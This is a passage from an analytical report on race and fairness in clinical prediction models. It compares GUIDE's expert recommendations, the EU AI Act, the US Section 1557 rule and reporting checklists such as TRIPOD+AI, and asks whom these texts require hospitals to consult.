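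Participants in that study judged a model that labelled loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Refusing one applicant a loan does not pass it to another, whereas a liver that one patient does not receive goes to someone else. Each session took about 95 minutes, and researchers had to turn some of the participants' ideas into formulas. The study shows that people without technical training can state precise criteria when they have help, but it does not show which criteria they would choose for organs.

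The strongest objection is that participants cannot foresee a formula's effects, and the type O error supports it. The objection also applies to experts, whose modelling missed the problem. A better consultation would have two rounds. Participants would first state their priorities, then see which patients would gain and lose under the resulting formula, and confirm or change those priorities. The American network did part of this. Elizabeth Miller's proposal for public comment, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, included a section on the likely impact on particular groups of patients. Monitoring after the launch is still necessary, because the type O problem appeared only once hospitals used the score.

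The timing of consultation is easier to fix. The kidney task force heard from patients before it recommended an equation, but British liver patients had to object to a score already in use. The UK's heart transplant rules also drew objections after they were in use. They ranked children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children were waiting five times as long, and that doctors and families pressed for a change. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week.

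## Expert guidance and law: where the two uses are treated differently

A transplant committee can ask patients about one score, but people who write general guidance or laws have to cover many models and decide whether treating a patient and rationing care need different rules. GUIDE, a set of American recommendations on using race as an input, gives separate advice for each. The European Union's AI Act also separates them, but draws the line in a different place. The main American rule uses the same wording for both.

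### How the GUIDE panel reached agreement

Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues published the 31 items in 2024 in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. A panel of 14 experts in fields including medicine, statistics, computer science, ethics, law and health policy developed them over five video meetings between November 2020 and November 2021. Members rated each item anonymously on a five-point scale, saw the ratings and comments, discussed and revised the item, and voted again. An item passed if at least 75% of those voting agreed or strongly agreed, so it could pass even if three of the 14 objected.

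Paulus and Kent, who devised the distinction between polar and non-polar predictions, chaired the panel with Keren Ladin. The organisers started from that distinction, and the panel endorsed it at its first meeting. The panel's support for separate rules is therefore weaker evidence than if its members had arrived at the idea independently of the organisers.

Patients contributed through two focus groups of two hours each. The organisers recruited participants of varied age, race, education and medical history, and used example cases to ask them when a model should include race. They presented the answers to the panel at its final meeting, after it had been discussing the items for a year.

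### Bias and fairness as separate questions

In GUIDE, "bias" means that a model is less accurate for some racial groups than for others, and "fairness" means that decisions do not systematically favour one group. Under GUIDE, developers should check every model for bias. Fairness is a concern mainly in polar decisions, as Paulus and Kent had argued.

The panel advises developers to look for bias by comparing calibration and AUC across groups, not error rates at a threshold. To show why, Ladin and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups and used the formula that had generated the patients' outcomes as the model, so the model was known to be correct.

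| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Average calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 42% | 78% |
| Specificity at a 10% threshold | 81% | 46% |

An auditor who required equal sensitivity would find a gap of 36 percentage points and might try to correct a model that was already right.

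Calibration cannot reveal label bias, so the panel also asks developers to consider whether the recorded outcome means the same thing in every group. The likely direction of the error can sometimes help interpret a difference between groups. For example, doctors tend to miss more diabetes in disadvantaged patients, which would make their recorded risk too low. But Black patients have a higher recorded risk than White patients, so missed diagnoses cannot explain the difference and may hide part of it.

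### What GUIDE advises on race

For decisions about a patient's own treatment, the panel says a model may include race only if the effect of race is statistically robust, independent of other facts the clinic could find out, and large enough to change some patients' decisions. The panel's reason, like Paulus and Kent's, is accuracy. A model without race may underestimate risk for a Black man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy and overestimate it for other men, and both errors can do harm. The panel also wants developers to explain why they included race, and clinicians to tell patients that the model uses it.

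Ladin and colleagues concede that better accuracy may bring only modest benefits in such decisions, and that a race-free model may often be preferable. They cite the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues. Kent and Sharad Goel helped write both that study and GUIDE.

When a model is used to ration care, the panel says that the decision to include race should depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities. Its example is a model that predicts diabetes in 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes, among whom Black patients had about a 35% higher risk than White patients. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest risk, Black patients would make up 31% of those selected using a race-free model and 51% of those selected using a race-aware one. With the race-free model, some White patients would get places ahead of Black patients at higher risk.

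In that example, the same choice improves accuracy and reduces disparities, but the two goals can conflict. Where a laboratory cannot measure cystatin C, the panel's conditions could allow a race-aware kidney equation for setting a Black patient's drug doses. The same equation would delay his placement on the transplant list, so the advice on rationing would weigh against using it there. A hospital following both pieces of advice would need two estimates of kidney function for the same patient. The panel urges great caution about reusing a model for a different decision.

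In its 14 items on rationing, the panel also asks hospitals to examine how a model would distribute care across racial groups, repeat the check regularly, and use models whose logic people can inspect. It treats prediction and fair allocation as separate tasks that need different expertise, and it does not choose a fairness criterion.

### The case for removing race everywhere

In 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics decided to remove race from all its clinical algorithms and guidelines. More specialties and institutions have since taken similar steps, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

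GUIDE itself lists three objections to using race: it treats people differently because of a racial category, it encourages doctors to see race as biological, and it may reduce patients' trust, although Ladin and colleagues know of no direct evidence of lost trust. Better accuracy does not resolve these objections, as with the older heart-risk calculator.

Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, add that people within a racial group may differ more genetically than the groups differ from one another, so race is a poor proxy for biology. Their best example is a calculator that estimates whether a woman who has had a caesarean can safely try a vaginal birth. The old version predicted lower success rates for Black and Hispanic women, who had half the odds of being recommended a vaginal birth. In 2021 its developers replaced race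 with a history of chronic high blood pressure, which Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues say explained the difference.

The panel's own conditions would also remove race from that calculator, since a clinic can easily record high blood pressure. The panel and supporters of a complete ban disagree about cases where nobody has found a replacement for race. Supporters of a ban can argue that developers have little reason to look for a replacement if they may keep using race until one is found. The panel answers that a ban would give patients worse predictions in the meantime. It also complains that developers of some new race-free equations, including this calculator, the kidney equation and the one for children's urinary infections, did not always show that the equations were well calibrated in each racial group.

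Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, think the gap in the old calculator's predictions probably reflected income, education and insurance. If so, the model turned the effects of past disadvantage into a reason for more surgery. This is a serious objection even to an accurate model. A woman choosing how to give birth needs to know her real chances, but a hospital that sees only the prediction may never ask why they are lower.

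Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues would keep race in algorithms where it helps to correct the effects of racism, which is close to the panel's advice on rationing. They also recommend equalised odds to make algorithms perform consistently across groups, but the simulation above shows how an accurate model can fail that test.

Even if race is banned as an input, a complex model may still infer it, as chest X-ray classifiers can. A developer could therefore comply with the ban and still have a model that treats groups differently.

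### Two routes into the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible.

The EU AI Act usually classifies diagnostic software as high-risk because it is a medical device. The high-risk category includes AI in products that need an outside safety check under certain EU product laws, and medical device law requires such a check for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Systems that guide decisions about access to care can be high-risk under Annex III, which lists specific uses. These include triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare.

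Article 27 requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights only for uses listed in Annex III. Before first using such a system, a public hospital, or a private one that provides public services, must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It must also plan human oversight and a way to handle complaints, and notify the national authority. A hospital that buys an ordinary X-ray classifier does not have to do this. The Act's other protections for patients make the same distinction.

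| | Diagnostic software | Emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | It is a medical device that needs an outside check | Annex III names the use |
| High-risk rules apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital must assess effects on fundamental rights | No | Yes |
| Hospital must tell patients that it uses the system | No | Yes, if the system helps make decisions about them |
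| Patient can demand an explanation of a decision | No | Yes, if the decision affects them significantly |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026. It postponed the rules by 12 months for medical devices and 16 months for the listed uses because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025).

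This division only roughly matches the one between detection and access. A classifier that orders a radiology department's reading queue affects who waits, but it may remain on the medical device route. The list also covers eligibility decisions when nothing is scarce. A private company's care-management score would probably fall outside the entry on public services, which covers public authorities and those acting for them.

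Triage software can fall under both routes. Under the amendment, the software's developer must follow the medical device procedure for safety checks. That provision does not mention the hospital, so the hospital's duty to assess effects on rights appears to remain. The amendment does not specify which start date applies to this software, so a cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier one.

The high-risk rules will not cover systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The European Commission can also limit some duties for medical devices where device law gives equivalent protection, which could widen the difference between the two routes.

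Another change in the amendment, already in force, applies to both routes. France, the Netherlands and some other countries restrict collecting data on race or ethnicity, as Ladin and colleagues note, so a hospital there may be unable to check whether a model is calibrated for each group. The amended Act gives both hospitals and developers a legal basis for using such sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The provision does not require hospitals to look for bias, and it gives them no legal basis for using ethnicity as a routine input.

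### Section 1557 in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the health department issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024, section 92.210).

Under the rule, a decision support tool is anything, automated or not, that a covered hospital, clinic or insurer uses to support clinical decisions. This includes an X-ray classifier, a kidney equation and a paper flowchart for rationing ventilators. The rule is broader than the AI Act, which would not cover a SOFA score that a nurse adds up by hand. The rule excludes tools for tasks such as billing, staffing and scheduling. The department's announcement, which appears in The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to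 Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, mentions AI, clinical algorithms and predictive analytics.

The rule makes no distinction between detection and access. It bans discrimination through these tools. Since 1 May 2025, it has also required organisations to make continuing "reasonable efforts" to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

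The rule sets no statistical test for what is reasonable. The department said that it would consider:

- the organisation's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or adapted it
- whether the developer had told it about possible discrimination
- whether it had a process for evaluating tools, such as questioning suppliers, reading the medical literature or reviewing complaints

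A large teaching hospital that had customised a model would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic using a standard calculator. Either could keep using a race-aware equation if it had a good reason and had dealt with the risks. This fits GUIDE's advice on a patient's own treatment. Giving race weight when rationing care would be harder to defend. The rule bans discrimination against any racial group, and the lawsuits over Covid-19 medicines relied partly on other civil rights laws that apply to federally funded programmes.

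The required search for tools with listed inputs, such as race or sex, can miss tools that discriminate without using them. A classifier that takes only an X-ray has no such input, so the search could miss it, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The search would find the care-management score that predicted spending, but only because the score used age and sex, and its inputs would not reveal that its label was faulty.

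In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that treated discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination. In June 2026 the health department listed the affected provisions in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force. The list did not include section 92.210.

### Reporting and appraisal tools

Hospitals rely on what developers report to judge a model. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Authors should describe known health inequalities between groups, say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way for each group, and report performance for important groups. They should also describe anything they did to make the model fair, and why.

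Chakradeo and colleagues describe reporting on fairness as mandatory under such guidelines, but the obligation is only to report. Researchers who did nothing about fairness can follow the checklist by saying so, and a hospital would then at least know that it had to do its own checks.

PROBAST helps reviewers judge whether flaws in a study could have distorted a model's results. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023) adds ten questions to it about racial and ethnic groups. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the data resemble the population that the model will serve, whether records are missing more often for some groups, and whether the predicted outcome is a biased substitute for the real one, a question that would have drawn attention to the cost score.

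The team tried a draft on four models, including the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease. The equations already had a high risk of bias under PROBAST, so the new questions did not change the rating, but they helped identify possible problems. The developers had data on few heart attacks and strokes among Black participants, and had excluded people with missing data. They had also not allowed for deaths from other causes, which probably made the equations overestimate risk, especially for Black people.

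Support for these questions is fairly thin. The team sent a survey to 21 experts and nine replied, only one of whom identified as an expert in health equity. All the proposed questions passed, but the experts were most divided on whether a model should avoid using race as a proxy for something developers could measure better. The average score was 7.5 out of 10, and answers varied widely.

The ten questions are the same for every model, whether or not it includes race and however it is used. They cover accuracy and the quality of the evidence, which matter both for detecting disease and for allocating care. But a reviewer could answer all ten without learning whether a hospital planned to use the model to ration places, so a decision about access needs a separate assessment of who would gain and lose.

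### Whom the texts require anyone to consult

The texts differ on whom developers or hospitals should consult and when. Only some of their provisions are binding.

| Text | Who takes part | When | How strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | Stakeholders, whom it does not specify | When rationing raises conflicts between principles of justice | Advice |
| AI Act, uses listed in Annex III | Representatives of affected groups, independent experts, civil society organisations | During the assessment before first use | Suggestion in the preamble |
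| AI Act, medical devices | Nobody named | – | None |
| Section 1557 rule | Patients who complain | After the hospital has used the tool | Organisations with 15 or more staff must have a complaints procedure |
| TRIPOD+AI | Patients and the public | At any stage of the research | Authors report what they did, or that they did nothing |

None of these documents requires a hospital to consult patients before it chooses a model or changes one to make it fairer. GUIDE comes closest for rationing, where it recommends public reasons, a chance to revise the rule and a way to appeal. For a patient's own treatment, it relies on the conversation with a doctor, which lets patients weigh a predicted risk against their own preferences but happens too late to influence what the model predicts.

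Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three people with type 2 diabetes to write questions that health professionals can ask about any algorithm. The questions include who developed it, whether patients had asked for it, and whether it could leave some groups with less care. Six people cannot represent everyone, but the questions reveal omissions that comparing error rates would miss.

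The Danish charts for judging whether a fetus is growing normally use Scandinavian data. Babies in families from Southeast Asia may be naturally smaller, so the charts can label a healthy fetus as too small, which leads to extra tests, worries the parents and takes up staff time. Clinician-researchers developed the scores that doctors use to track Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, without involving patients. A child whose disease scores as mild may still be exhausted, and fatigue is one of the symptoms that patients most want doctors to treat.
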